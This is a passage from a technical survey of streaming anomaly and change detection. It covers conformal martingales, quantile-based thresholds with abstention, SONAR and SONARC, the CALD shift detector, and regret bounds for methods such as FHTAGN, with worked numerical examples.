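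The function f(p) = 0.15 · p^(−0.85), which Bhattacharyya and Ramdas use in a simulation, multiplies the stake by 53 when p is 0.001 and by 0.27 when p is 0.5. On normal data the stake shrinks steadily, typically to about 10⁻⁴⁵⁵ after 1,000 observations. After a change, it has to recover from this loss before it can trigger an alarm. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas prove that the delay of the standard method can grow in proportion to the length of the normal period. Their remedy starts a new stake at every observation and combines the stakes with suitable weights. With scores learned from the stream, its delay has the same leading term as when both distributions are known, which is log T / D(Q‖P) under a cap on the false-alarm probability and log γ / D(Q‖P) for an average time γ to a false alarm. In their simulation, where the mean of a Gaussian rose by 1.2, restarting reduced the median delay by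 a factor of up to about 350.

Methods based on ranks can also miss a change. If the score is a reading's distance from 0 and the readings switch from a standard Gaussian to its positive half, the distribution of scores stays the same and the p-values remain uniform. *Conformal Blindness* (2026) constructs a less obvious case, in which the score is the best possible one for conformal prediction and uses full knowledge of the distribution before the change. The p-values still remain uniform after a drastic change, so no conformal martingale built on that score can detect it.

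Even a correct alarm shows only that the distribution has changed. It does not show which observations are anomalous, or whether the cause is a shift in normal behaviour or a surge in anomalies. For this reason, the software described in *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* lets the user decide whether to retrain or recalibrate.

### Thresholds that follow the stream

Sun and colleagues combine change detection with decisions about individual observations, defining an anomaly as a score in the top tail of its distribution. Scores are independent and, between change points, share an unknown continuous distribution. The detector must estimate the cut-off quantile, such as the 99th percentile, from the scores it has seen since the last change.

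It does so with a confidence sequence, a series of intervals that contain the true value at all times simultaneously with a chosen probability. Howard and Ramdas (2019), in *Sequential estimation of quantiles with applications to best-arm identification and A/B testing*, provide one for all quantiles at once. Let Q̂ₜ(β) be the β-quantile of the first t scores and

uₜ = 0.85 · √((ln ln(et) + 0.8 · ln(1612/α)) / t).

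With probability at least 1 − α, the true β-quantile lies between Q̂ₜ(β − uₜ) and Q̂ₜ(β + uₜ) for every t and every β. Sun and colleagues double the margin to 2uₜ. Their detector flags scores above this wider interval, labels scores below it normal, and abstains on scores inside it. As long as the intervals contain the true quantile, the detector makes no mistakes.

They also prove that a detector that never abstains cannot keep its number of mistakes constant as the stream gets longer, even if the distribution never changes. Suppose the scores come either from a Gaussian with mean 0 or from one with mean 1/√T, both with standard deviation 1. Even after T scores, the best test for telling the two apart has an error rate of about 31%. Their 99th percentiles differ by 1/√T, and about 0.027√T of the T scores fall between them. A detector that uses the wrong percentile gets all of these scores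 wrong, so the expected number of mistakes grows at least in proportion to √T.

With probability at least 1 − 2α, the detector with abstention makes no mistakes on an i.i.d. stream and abstains on order √T scores. The share of scores on which it abstains falls towards zero, but the fall can be slow for a high percentile. With α = 1% and the 99th percentile, 0.99 + 2uₜ stays above 1 for roughly the first 350,000 scores, so the detector cannot flag anything before then. Over the first million scores, it would abstain on about 20,000, including roughly 8,400 of the 10,000 anomalies. The lower bound for a detector that never abstains corresponds to only about 27 mistakes in a million scores. Howard and Ramdas also give a narrower interval for a single fixed quantile, which would allow the detector to start flagging after about 3,600 scores.

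To find change points, the detector computes confidence intervals for the quantile of the scores. Some use stretches of scores that start at the beginning of the current phase, and others use stretches that end at the latest score. If the distribution has not changed, all the intervals should contain the true quantile. If no value lies in all of them, the detector declares a change and discards the old scores. This test uses backward confidence sequences, which Shekhar and Ramdas proposed in 2023.

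The delay depends on the quantile shift Δ. If the quantile has risen, Δ measures how far one can raise the level in the old distribution and lower it in the new one before the two quantiles meet. Sun and colleagues bound the delay by

(80/Δ²) · ln(1612/(αΔ²))

provided that the old phase contained at least about as many scores. The bound holds with probability at least 1 − αT on a stream of length T, so α has to be much smaller than 1/T.

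For the 99th percentile, Δ cannot exceed 0.01, because a quantile level cannot exceed 1. When the mean of a standard Gaussian rises by 0.5, Δ is about 0.006. With α = 10⁻¹⁰, which gives a failure probability of at most 2% on a stream of 200 million scores, the delay bound is about 93 million scores. For the median, the same shift gives a Δ of about 0.099 and a delay bound of about 290,000 scores. CUSUM detects this shift after about 100 observations, but it requires both distributions to be known. The 1/Δ² rate is the best possible in the worst case, although the constants in the bound are conservative.

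When the distribution changes several times, mistakes can occur only during the detection delays, so the total number of mistakes does not grow with the stream length T. With H changes, the number of abstentions is of order √(HT), plus the delays. The proof requires each phase to be long enough for the detector to find the previous change and collect enough data to find the next one. It does not cover gradual drift or scores that depend on earlier scores.

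If the team has old datasets from known settings, the detector can use them to abstain less. It adds an old dataset to the current phase only if that dataset's confidence interval is the only one that overlaps the stream's. Irrelevant old data can delay correct decisions, but this delay does not grow with the length of the stream. The next table shows averages over 1,000 simulated streams of 2,000 Gaussian scores each. The three standard methods for setting a threshold abstained on 30%, 15% and 0% of scores.

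| Stream | Abstentions | Mistakes | Mistakes of the standard methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shift | 12.1% | 0 | 4 to 9 |
| With shifts | 32.7% | 5.2 | 195 to 225 |
| With shifts, using old datasets | 18.9% | 2.0 | 155 to 173 |

Operators of a cloud computing service wanted alarms on 0.001% of its anomaly scores. The detector flagged 0.008%, which was eight times the target but far below the 2.9% flagged by DSpot, a standard method. The detector also abstained on 13.6% of the scores, and someone would have to deal with those.

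### Relearning normal behaviour with SONAR

A new threshold does not help if the shift has spoiled the ranking of the scores. Suk and Kpotufe update the scoring model itself with SONAR, a variant of the OCSVM that processes each observation once. SONAR replaces the high-dimensional map φ with a fixed number of random sine and cosine features, so its memory use does not grow with the stream. From here on, x stands for these features, which lie on a sphere of radius 1. SONAR minimizes

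F(w, ρ) = ½(‖w‖² + ρ²) − λρ + E[max(0, ρ − ⟨w, x⟩)]

and flags x when ⟨w, x⟩ is below ρ. The main difference from the OCSVM is the term ½ρ². It makes the objective strongly convex, which means that it curves upwards at a minimum rate in every direction. The solution is therefore unique, and simple step-by-step updates approach it quickly. Suk and Kpotufe show that the OCSVM objective lacks this property.

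When observation xₜ arrives, SONAR sets Zₜ to 1 if ⟨wₜ₋₁, xₜ⟩ ≤ ρₜ₋₁ and to 0 otherwise. With step size η, it then updates

wₜ = (1 − η)wₜ₋₁ + ηZₜxₜ

ρₜ = (1 − η)ρₜ₋₁ + η(λ − Zₜ)

A flagged observation pulls w towards itself and lowers the threshold ρ, while an unflagged one moves ρ slightly towards λ. For example, with λ = 0.05, step size η = 0.01 and ρ = 0.03, an unflagged observation raises ρ to 0.0302 and a flagged one lowers it to 0.0202. In the theory, the step size shrinks like 1/t.

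The false-alarm rate of the exact solution is below λ. At the minimum, the derivative of F with respect to ρ is zero, which for continuous scores gives

P(⟨w, x⟩ < ρ) = λ − ρ.

The left side is the false-alarm rate, which is less than λ because the threshold ρ at the solution is positive. This guarantee assumes that some plane at least ½ from the centre of the sphere separates all normal data from the centre.

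The theory covers misses only through the margin r = ρ/‖w‖, the distance between the boundary plane and the centre. A larger margin means a smaller accepted cap. Suk and Kpotufe prove that SONAR's margin is at least r*, the largest possible margin of a plane that leaves all normal data in the cap. For a given direction and margin r, let L be the average amount by which normal points fall short of the plane. If λr > L, the lowest possible value of F is −(λr − L)²/(2(1 + r²)). The plane with margin r* has L = 0, so SONAR's solution can do at least as well only if r/√(1 + r²) is at least r*/√(1 + r*²). Since r/√(1 + r²) increases with r, it follows that r ≥ r*.

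At a margin of 0.5, the cap covers every direction within 60 degrees of its centre, and at 0.6, every direction within 53 degrees. SONAR misses every anomaly in the accepted cap, and the theorem doesn't limit how many fall there. SONAR can miss more anomalies with a smaller cap than with a larger one if the two point in different directions. Suk and Kpotufe leave direct bounds on the miss rate for specific kinds of anomalies to future work. They also show that the exact OCSVM solution satisfies the same limits on false alarms and margin, so SONAR's main proven advantage is that it reaches a good solution faster.

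After T i.i.d. observations, the squared distance between SONAR's current values of (w, ρ) and the exact solution is at most of order log T · log(1/δ)/T, with probability at least 1 − δ. The false-alarm rate is then below λ at the slightly relaxed threshold (1 − ε)ρ, and the margin is within a factor 1 − ε of the exact solution's, if

T / log T ≥ constant · log(1/δ) / (ελ)².

The product ελ appears because the threshold ρ is at most λ, so a relative error of ε requires an absolute precision of about ελ. With ε = 0.1, 1/(ελ)² is 40,000 for λ = 0.05 and 1 million for λ = 0.01.

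### Carrying the old solution across a change

SONAR can sometimes keep working after a change without a restart. Suppose the distribution changes after t₀ observations and n new observations have arrived since. Unrolling the updates shows that SONAR flags x exactly when

⟨w₀, x⟩ < ρ₀ + λn/t₀ − (1/t₀) · Σ Zₛ(1 + ⟨x, xₛ⟩)

where w₀ and ρ₀ are the values at the change and the sum runs over the new observations. The sum cannot be negative because inner products on the sphere are never below −1. The new false-alarm rate is therefore at most the rate of the old detector with its threshold raised by λn/t₀. If t₀ is 100,000, n is 1,000 and λ is 0.05, the threshold rises by only 0.0005. If the old boundary also suits the new data, false alarms stay low from the start.

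The transfer theorem includes a second bound for changes that make the old boundary useless. Under this bound, the false-alarm rate approaches that of the new solution as n grows, with an error of order 1/√n up to logarithmic factors. The published proof covers only the first bound, and the second appears to require resetting the step size at the change. Without a reset, the old solution still has 99% of the weight after a million old observations and 10,000 new ones.

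The theorem also covers the margin, which grows with each unflagged observation and can shrink with each flagged one. A smooth transfer therefore requires the old detector to raise few false alarms on the new data. In one simulation, two clusters of normal data kept their centres but became half as wide. SONAR kept a low false-alarm rate and a large margin without restarting, while a restarted copy still accepted an unnecessarily large region 10% of the way into the new phase.

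### Deciding when to restart

For larger changes, Suk and Kpotufe propose SONARC, which runs several copies of SONAR alongside the main one. Copy m resets its step size every 2ᵐ observations, so it depends less on old data. SONARC compares the main learner with the last solution that each copy reached before a reset, and restarts the whole procedure if

‖(wₜ, ρₜ) − (wₜ,ₘ, ρₜ,ₘ)‖² ≥ C · log T · log(1/δ) / 2ᵐ

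for some m, where T is the length of the stream and C is a sufficiently large constant. If the exact solution has not changed, the main learner and the copy are both close to it and therefore close to each other. A restart then happens with probability at most δ.

The test is not very sensitive to short-lived changes. With T = 1 million, δ = one in a million and, optimistically, C = 1, a copy that resets every 16,384 observations triggers a restart only if it is at least 0.11 away from the main learner. A copy that resets every 1,024 observations must be at least 0.43 away, but with λ = 0.05 any two exact solutions are at most 0.21 apart. Two copies that had both settled on their exact solutions could therefore never trigger a restart, however large the change.

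SONARC's guarantee for the second half of phases without a restart limits the margin as well as the false-alarm rate. Each phase must meet the same length requirement as an i.i.d. stream, which is about 40,000 observations for ε = 0.1 and λ = 0.05, ignoring constants and logarithms. With the logarithms included and δ set to one in a billion, the requirement is about 14 million observations, or almost five months at 100,000 observations a day.

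The restriction to phases without a restart matters because a restart is the intended response to a large change. After SONARC restarts, the ordinary guarantee for i.i.d. data applies if enough of the phase remains, but no theorem limits how long the restart takes or how many false alarms occur before it. Because the data must also be i.i.d. within each phase, someone who keeps changing the distribution can prevent any phase from becoming long enough for the guarantee to apply. Regret bounds are better suited to that case.

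In simulations with ten phases of 10,000 observations, SONARC detected an average of 8.85 of the nine changes. Its false-alarm rate and margin were close to those of a version given the change points, while SONAR without restarts had more false alarms and a smaller margin. The phases were far shorter than the theory requires for the λ used, 0.01. Suk and Kpotufe tuned the restart threshold on simulated data without changes.

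SONARC restarts only when the best boundary moves, so it can ignore harmless changes. In another simulation, normal data stayed within a disc but became concentrated in a different part of it. A version with a general-purpose change detector restarted and had to relearn the boundary. SONARC did not restart, and both versions ended with a false-alarm rate of 0.03%.

Results on real data were mixed. On sensor readings from a water-circulation test rig, with λ = 0.5%, SONARC had a false-alarm rate of 0.07% over the whole stream but missed 55% of the anomalies. SONAR's final model, applied to the entire dataset, had a false-alarm rate of 38% and missed 27% of the anomalies. A low false-alarm rate during the stream therefore does not mean that the final model works on earlier data. On network traffic from smart devices, SONAR had fewer false alarms than an OCSVM trained in the same way but missed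 more attacks. SONARC never restarted on this traffic, which suggests that it was fairly stable.

### Detecting shifts that harm a model's predictions

The distinction between harmful and harmless changes also matters for tabular foundation models. These are neural networks that learn from millions of synthetic tables and can then classify the rows of a new table from labelled examples, without further training. They can become inaccurate without warning when new rows differ from the examples. *When to Trust a PFN* (Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues, 2026) proposes a detector called CALD that checks a batch of new rows without their labels.

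CALD briefly fine-tunes the last part of the network to contradict its earlier predictions on the new batch while still correctly classifying a small labelled set, the anchor set. If the batch resembles the anchor set, these two aims conflict and the error on the anchor set stays relatively high. If the batch is very different, the network can change its predictions there with less effect on the anchor set. CALD repeats the procedure on K batches known to be normal and raises an alarm if the new batch's anchor error is unusually low compared with theirs.

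As with conformal p-values, the false-alarm guarantee comes from ranking. If the new batch comes from the same distribution as the K normal batches, the probability of an alarm is at most α + 1/(K + 1). With α = 5% and K = 99, this is 6%. The bound applies to each batch, so a team that checks one batch an hour could get more than one false alarm a day. The bound holds only if the team fixes all settings in advance. In their main experiments, Nguyen and colleagues chose learning rates using data known to be shifted, which the guarantee does not cover, but they also tested a fixed configuration that it does cover.

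The guarantee that CALD can detect a shift is weaker. The separation theorem gives a lower bound on how much the expected anchor error drops under a shift:

Tη(γ − εB) − O(T²η²)

Here T is the number of fine-tuning steps, η is the learning rate, and γ measures how strongly the two aims conflict on normal data. The quantity ε measures how much conflict remains on the shifted data, and B combines constants that depend on the network and data. The bound is useful only if ε < γ/B and the steps are small. Nguyen and colleagues estimated these quantities on ten benchmarks, and none met the condition. The theorem therefore covers only extreme shifts, in which the old and new data barely overlap.

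Nguyen and colleagues measured the conflict directly during fine-tuning and found it weaker on shifted data in nine of the ten benchmarks, as the theory predicts. Across 14 datasets, CALD matched or outperformed 15 other methods on harmful shifts and offered the best trade-off on harmless ones. These results support the proposed mechanism for moderate shifts, but CALD has a proven limit only on false alarms.

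## Regret bounds for arbitrary sequences with feedback

Regret bounds hold for every sequence of observations, including one chosen by an opponent, whereas phase-by-phase guarantees require each phase of a stream to be i.i.d. and long enough to learn from. Regret bounds can be this general because they limit a detector's mistakes only relative to those of alternatives that face the same sequence. They also require someone to label at least some of the observations.

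### How a bound can hold for every sequence

Online convex programming, a framework that Martin Zinkevich defined in 2003, treats learning as a game of T rounds. In round t, the learner picks a point uₜ from a convex set, such as a threshold or the parameters of a model. An opponent then reveals a convex loss function fₜ, and the learner pays fₜ(uₜ). The regret against a comparator u is

Σₜ fₜ(uₜ) − Σₜ fₜ(u)

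Static regret is measured against the best fixed u. Dynamic regret is measured against a sequence u₁, …, u_T that may change every round.

The simplest learner uses gradient descent. After each round it moves a step of size η against the slope gₜ of the loss, and if this takes it outside the permitted set, it returns to the nearest point inside. The proof tracks its distance from the comparator:

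‖uₜ₊₁ − u‖² ≤ ‖uₜ − u‖² − 2η⟨gₜ, uₜ − u⟩ + η²‖gₜ‖²

Because fₜ is convex, the inner product is at least fₜ(uₜ) − fₜ(u), the regret in that round. A round with large regret therefore brings the learner closer to the comparator, and since the distance between them cannot fall below zero, the total regret is limited. If the set has diameter D and no slope exceeds G, summing over T rounds gives a regret of at most D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2. With η = D/(G√T), this bound equals DG√T. For D = G = 1 and T = 10,000, the learner's total loss exceeds that of the best fixed point by at most 100, an average of 0.01 per round. The proof uses no probability model, so the bound holds however the opponent chooses the losses.

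The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) notes that dynamic regret guarantees are strictly stronger than static ones. But no learner can have low dynamic regret against every sequence of comparators. If the opponent tosses a fair coin each round, a comparator that can change every round can match all the tosses in hindsight, while any learner gets about half of them wrong. Dynamic bounds therefore depend on how much the comparator moves, usually measured by its path length, the sum of the distances between successive points.

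### Predicting the next observation

Raginsky and colleagues apply this framework to anomaly detection in FHTAGN ("Filtering and Hedging for Time-varying Anomaly recoGNition"). In the filtering step, a model predicts each observation from the earlier ones. In the hedging step, the detector flags the observation if its likelihood under that prediction is below a threshold. Scores in this section are likelihoods, so a lower score means a more anomalous observation.

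The models belong to an exponential family, a class that includes Gaussian distributions and the Bernoulli distribution for yes-or-no events. Their densities have the form

p_θ(x) = exp(⟨θ, φ(x)⟩ − Φ(θ))

where φ(x) is a numerical summary of the observation, θ contains the parameters, and Φ(θ) makes the total probability equal 1. The learner pays the log loss, −log p_θ(x), which is convex in θ. For a yes-or-no event, φ(x) is 1 or 0 and θ is the log-odds. A prediction of 50% costs 0.69 whatever happens, while a prediction of 1% costs 4.6 if the event occurs.

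FHTAGN updates θ by mirror descent, a generalization of gradient descent that can measure distance in other ways. Here the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new models. If Λ is the set of permitted parameters and ℓₜ is the log loss on the latest observation, the next θ minimizes

ηₜ⟨∇ℓₜ(θₜ), θ⟩ + D(p_θₜ‖p_θ)

over Λ. The first term favours parameters that would have predicted the latest observation better, and the second keeps the model close to the previous one. As long as the result stays inside Λ, the update is a simple average. If μₜ is the value of φ(x) that the model expects, then

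μₜ₊₁ = (1 − ηₜ)μₜ + ηₜφ(xₜ)

With ηₜ = 1/t, the model predicts the average of all past observations. With ηₜ = 1/√t, it gives more weight to recent ones.

Raginsky and colleagues prove that, with ηₜ = 1/t, the total log loss exceeds that of the best fixed model in Λ by at most

(K + M)²(log T + 1)/H

K is half the largest norm of φ(xₜ) in the data, and M is half the largest norm of the mean of φ(x) under any permitted model, so the slope of the loss is at most 2(K + M). H sets a minimum curvature for the loss, because the second derivative of Φ must be at least 2H in every direction throughout Λ. This derivative is the covariance matrix of φ(x) under the model, so the condition rules out models that are almost certain about some feature and models in which one feature almost determines another.

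The regret is logarithmic because of the curvature. In each round, the curvature reduces the regret by the divergence between the current model and the comparator. With ηₜ = 1/t, these reductions cancel the terms that grow as the step size shrinks. The remaining terms add at most (K + M)²/(Ht) in round t, and the sum of 1/t up to T is at most log T + 1.

Suppose a model predicts one yes-or-no event and may give it any probability between 10% and 90%. The second derivative of Φ is p(1 − p), which is at least 0.09, so H is 0.045. K is 0.5 and M is 0.45. For T = 10,000, the regret bound is about 205, or 0.02 per observation. By comparison, always predicting 50% has a loss of 0.69 per observation. Widening the range to between 1% and 99% adds better models of rare events to the comparison, but it lowers H to about 0.005 and raises the bound about tenfold, to 2,040.

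Raginsky and colleagues also show that the bound almost exactly matches the minimax value, which is the regret when both the learner and the opponent play as well as possible. In that game, the opponent may choose any loss with the same limits on slope and curvature. An opponent who can choose only observations has fewer options, because every loss must then be a log loss from one exponential family. For a single yes-or-no event, the Krichevsky–Trofimov estimator, which adds one half to the count of each outcome, has a regret of at most ½ log T + log 2, or about 5.3 for T = 10,000. Samanta, Karamchandani and Nair (2026), in *Sequence prediction under a lying oracle*, list it among the estimators with optimal or near-optimal regret under log loss.

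The filter can also work with noisy observations if the team knows how the noise behaves. It needs a function h of the noisy observation z whose average over the noise is φ(x), the summary of the true observation. If noise flips each bit with probability 10%, h(z) = (z − 0.1)/0.8, so a recorded 1 becomes 1.125 and a recorded 0 becomes −0.125. The regret bound then applies to the expected log loss on the clean data. When the flip rate is 45%, these values are 5.5 and −4.5, which makes K and the bound much larger. The proof requires the noise to be independent over time and to have one fixed distribution, and an attacker who changes selected bits violates both conditions.

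### Competing with a model that moves

With the larger steps ηₜ = 1/√t, FHTAGN also has a bound against a comparator θ₁, θ₂, … that changes over time. If V is the comparator's path length, the total log loss exceeds the comparator's by at most

4M√T · V + (K + M)²(2√T − 1)/H

Each move of the comparator can increase the divergence tracked in the proof by up to 4M times the size of the move. Dividing by the step size, which is 1/√T by the end of the stream, gives the factor √T. The second term comes from using larger steps and applies even if the comparator never moves. If V grows as fast as √T, the first term grows in proportion to T and the bound no longer guarantees sublinear regret.

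For example, suppose the frequency of the event switches between 20% and 50% three times in 10,000 observations, and predictions must stay between 10% and 90%. Each change moves the log-odds by 1.39, so V is about 4.2 and the bound is about 4,740. Always predicting 50% has a regret of only about 960 against the same comparator, so the bound does not show that FHTAGN has learned anything. If the same three changes were spread evenly over a million observations, the bound would be 0.048 per observation, half the regret of always predicting 50%.

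Gokcesu and Kozat (2018), in *Online Anomaly Detection With Minimax Optimal Density Estimation in Nonstationary Environments*, obtain a much lower regret against models that change abruptly. Their method starts a new estimator at every observation and averages the predictions of all the estimators, with weights that depend on past performance. The log loss of this mixture exceeds that of any particular way of switching between estimators by at most −log Q, where Q is the initial weight on that way of switching. If the best comparator has C constant segments of lengths t₁, …, t_C, not knowing where they start costs at most

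Σᵢ log tᵢ + Σᵢ₍ᵢ<C₎ log(tᵢ + 1)

on top of the regret within each segment. The total is of order C log T. For the four segments of 2,500 observations in the example, the extra cost is about 55 and the regret within the segments is at most about 159. The total of 214 is well below the 960 for always predicting 50%. The disadvantage is that the number of estimators grows with the stream, so the ten-thousandth prediction combines 10,000 of them. FHTAGN does the same amount of work for every observation.

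*Dynamic Regret for Strongly Adaptive Methods and Optimality of Online KRR* (2021) improves on the V√T rate for comparators that drift gradually. It proves a rate of √(TV), up to logarithmic factors, for losses with curvature in every direction. With V = 25 and T = 10,000, √(TV) is 500 and V√T is 2,500, ignoring constants. Even faster rates are possible for curved losses, but their constants grow with the number of parameters d. *Dimension-Optimal Dynamic Regret in Exp-Concave Online Learning* (2026) reduces this growth from d^(2/3) to d^(1/3), without requiring the learner to know the path length. With 75,000 parameters, the factor falls from about 1,800 to about 42.

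### Moving the threshold after a mistake

In its hedging step, FHTAGN converts the likelihood of each observation into a score ζₜ with an increasing function such as the logarithm, and flags the observation if ζₜ is below the threshold τₜ. A user then provides a label yₜ, which is +1 for an anomaly and −1 for a normal observation. The detector lowers the threshold by η after a false alarm, raises it by η after a miss, and leaves it unchanged after a correct decision. The threshold always stays between user-set limits τ_min and τ_max, and R is the distance between them.

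If the threshold can be any number in an interval, no theorem can guarantee that a detector makes almost as few mistakes as the best fixed threshold on every sequence. Suppose the threshold lies between 0 and 1, and scores below it count as anomalies. An opponent starts with a score of 0.5 and labels it by tossing a coin. If the label is "anomaly", a perfect threshold must be above 0.5, so the next score is 0.75. If the label is "normal", the next score is 0.25. The opponent keeps halving the remaining interval in this way. Any detector gets half of the labels wrong on average, but in hindsight some fixed threshold gets all of them right.

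Raginsky and colleagues therefore measure the comparator by its hinge loss,

ℓₜ(τ) = max(0, 1 − (τ − ζₜ)yₜ)

which is zero only if the score is on the correct side of τ and at least 1 away from it. They prove that with η = R/√T, every threshold τ in the permitted range satisfies

number of mistakes ≤ Σₜ ℓₜ(τ) + R√T

The proof is a version of the gradient-descent argument. When the detector makes a mistake, 1 − ℓₜ(τ) is at most (τ − τₜ)yₜ, so a comparator with a low hinge loss must lie in the direction the threshold moves. Each such mistake reduces the squared distance between the detector's threshold and the comparator, which starts at no more than R². In the halving example, the scores move closer and closer to the perfect threshold, so that threshold's hinge loss is close to 1 per observation and the detector's mistakes are consistent with the theorem.

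The bound's usefulness depends heavily on the scale of the scores. Suppose T is 10,000, R is 1, and every score is 0.1 from a perfect threshold. The regret term R√T is 100, but the perfect threshold has a hinge loss of 0.9 on every observation, or 9,000 in total, so the bound allows 9,100 mistakes in 10,000 decisions. Multiplying all scores and the threshold range by 10 puts every score at a distance of 1 from the perfect threshold, which reduces the hinge loss to zero. The regret term rises to 1,000, and the total bound falls to 1,000 because no other term remains.

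This rescaling also multiplies the step size by 10, so the detector makes the same decisions and the bound of 1,000 mistakes applies to the original version too. The actual number of mistakes can be lower still. For example, if anomalies score 0.4, normal observations score 0.6 and the threshold starts at 0, the detector misses the first 41 anomalies while the threshold rises in steps of 0.01, and then makes no more mistakes.

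Two later methods, one by Gokcesu and Kozat and the other by Neyshabouri and Kozat (2018) in *Sequential Outlier Detection based on Incremental Decision Trees*, have regret of order log T instead of √T. They replace the hinge loss with the logistic loss, log(1 + exp(−(τ − ζₜ)yₜ)), which is curved. But the constants in their bounds grow exponentially with the range. The next table applies the three theorems to the example, weighting both kinds of mistake equally.

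| Method | Regret term, range 1 | Loss of the perfect threshold, range 1 | Regret term, range 10 | Loss of the perfect threshold, range 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raginsky and colleagues | 100 | 9,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Gokcesu and Kozat | 156 | 6,444 | 610,000 | 3,133 |
| Neyshabouri and Kozat | 14 | 6,444 | 112,000 | 3,133 |

Each mistake has a logistic loss of at least 0.69, so the number of mistakes is at most the sum of the two terms divided by 0.69. For range 1, Neyshabouri and Kozat's bound allows about 9,300 mistakes. Even at the best scale between the two, it allows about 7,800. The better rate in T does not help much here because the perfect threshold has a large logistic loss.

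Restricting the detector to a finite list of thresholds works better in this example. A standard method, exponential weights, gives each of N thresholds a weight, reduces the weight of every threshold that would have made a mistake, and picks one at random in proportion to the weights. Its expected number of mistakes exceeds that of the best threshold on the list by at most √(T ln N / 2). With 11 thresholds spaced 0.1 apart, at least one makes no mistakes, so the method's expected number of mistakes is at most about 110. The method needs a label for every observation.

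*Adversarial Laws of Large Numbers and Optimal Regret in Online Classification* (2021) proves that the best possible regret for general classes of rules is of order √(dT), where d is the largest number of mistakes that an opponent can force on every deterministic learner even though some rule in the class makes none. A class of 11 thresholds has d = 3, but the class of all thresholds in an interval has infinite d, which is why the opponent's halving strategy succeeds there.

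FHTAGN's bound on mistakes covers only fixed thresholds. *Regret Minimization with Concept Drift* considers a comparator that changes slowly, apart from at most K large shifts, while an adversary controls both the inputs and the labels. It gives regret bounds for a general but inefficient method and analyses an efficient algorithm for linear boundaries.

### When only some decisions get a label

Labeling usually takes an expert's time, so FHTAGN has a version that requests labels selectively. It asks for a label with probability 1/(1 + |ζₜ − τₜ|), which is 91% for a score 0.1 from the threshold, 50% at a distance of 1 and 10% at a distance of 9. The expected number of mistakes over all observations has the same bound as with full feedback. The bound still holds because mistakes far from the threshold are more informative. In the proof, a labeled mistake at distance a counts as 1 + a mistakes,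 and the detector sees its label with probability 1/(1 + a), so each mistake counts once on average.

Rescaling the scores now changes the detector. In the example, multiplying them by 10 lowers the rate of label requests for scores near the final threshold from about 91% to about 50%. Raw likelihoods cause the opposite problem, because for data with hundreds of features they can be as small as e⁻¹⁰⁰. Every score is then practically at the threshold, and the detector requests almost every label. The bound R√T follows from the step size η = R/√T, whereas the value 1/√T in the published theorem gives (R² + 1)√T/2. For R = 10 and T = 10,000, the bound is then 5,050 instead of 1,000.

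The third version accepts labels at arbitrary times that the detector does not control. If m of T observations get labels, the number of mistakes on those m exceeds the comparator's hinge loss on them by at most

½(1 + m/T) · R√T

With T = 10,000, R = 10 and 1,000 labels, the bound is 550. It is lower than with full feedback only because it excludes mistakes on the 9,000 unlabeled observations.

This omission matters most when people label only the observations that the detector flags. FHTAGN starts its threshold at τ_min, so if no score ever falls below τ_min, it never raises an alarm, never receives a label, and never changes its threshold. It then satisfies the theorem because it has made no mistakes on labelled observations, even though it misses every anomaly.

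Learning theorists call this kind of feedback apple tasting, because a person finds out whether an apple is bad only by tasting it. In *Apple Tasting* (2023), the learner receives a label only when it predicts 1, but its regret includes the mistakes it cannot see. To learn about its misses, a detector with this feedback has to flag some observations that look normal. Still, according to *Apple Tasting Revisited* (2021), the best achievable regret in the basic problem is of order √T, even against an adversary. *Self-Directed Apple Tasting* (2026) lets the learner choose the order in which it examines a known set of items, as an investigator with a backlog of cases might.

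Regret is usually higher when the number of labels is fixed in advance. *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback* (2026), which studies how to choose between language models, finds that having labels on only m of T rounds multiplies its regret bound by √(T/m), or about 3.2 when one observation in ten is labeled. It also argues that requesting labels at regular intervals gives the optimal dependence on m.

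### FHTAGN in experiments

Raginsky and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data with 1,000 observations of 500 bits each. Noise flipped each bit with probability 10%, and the underlying frequencies changed abruptly after 100, 500 and 700 observations. They defined the true anomalies as the 25 observations after each change, 75 in total. In one experiment the detector could request labels, and in the other it received a label for every alarm and for 20% of misses.

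They also used the Enron corpus, a collection of about 500,000 emails from the collapsed energy company. For each of 902 days between 1999 and 2002, a vector of 75,511 bits recorded which addresses had sent or received email. They labeled a day anomalous if the word counts in its emails differed enough, on average, from those of the previous ten days. FHTAGN requested labels for 91 days, but because each label required a comparison with earlier days, they had to process the text of 523 days.

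| Data and feedback | Detector | False alarms | Misses | Total errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, requested labels | FHTAGN | 3 | 27 | 30 |
| Synthetic, requested labels | Best fixed threshold | 8 | 36 | 44 |
| Synthetic, labels for alarms and some misses | FHTAGN | 3 | 31 | 34 |
| Synthetic, labels for alarms and some misses | Best fixed threshold | 9 | 37 | 46 |
| Enron, requested labels | FHTAGN | 35 | 38 | 73 |
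| Enron, requested labels | Best fixed threshold | 96 | 47 | 143 |

FHTAGN beat the best fixed threshold in every experiment, even though that threshold used the same likelihoods and was chosen in hindsight with all the labels. This is possible because FHTAGN's threshold can move, but the regret bound does not guarantee this result. On the synthetic data, FHTAGN still missed 36% of the anomalies with requested labels and 41% with the other kind of feedback.

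The definitions of an anomaly suit the method. In the synthetic data, the 25th observation after a change is an anomaly and the 26th is not, although both come from the same distribution. An anomaly in this data is an observation that arrives before the model has had time to adapt. On the Enron data, a method scores well by detecting unusual topics, not fraud. Still, some of the most anomalous days fell close to real events, including 18 October 2001, two days after Enron announced a quarterly loss of $618 million.

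In five later experiments, Gokcesu and Kozat's detector ranked anomalies better than FHTAGN, as measured by AUROC. In four of them, all the detectors used the same threshold method, so the advantage came from the density model. The fifth had no labels, and each detector used the threshold step size that gave it the best result. *Online anomaly detection with bandwidth optimized hierarchical kernel density estimators* extends this line of work to kernel density estimators, which build a density from many small bumps centred on past observations. The method also has proven performance guarantees.

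### Why low regret is weak protection against an attacker

When anomalies are rare, a detector that finds none of them can still satisfy a regret bound. Suppose 50 of 100,050 observations are anomalies. Even if R is 1 and the best threshold has no hinge loss, the bound allows 316 mistakes, but a detector that never raises an alarm makes only 50. At the same anomaly rate, the bound rules out such a detector only after about 4 million observations, or 40 days at 100,000 a day. With R = 10, this takes about 400 million observations, or 11 years.

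Giving misses more weight does not solve the problem. If a miss carries 100 times the weight of a false alarm, the total loss from missing all 50 anomalies rises by a factor of 100, but the regret bound of Neyshabouri and Kozat rises by a factor of 10,000, because it depends on the square of the higher weight divided by the lower one.

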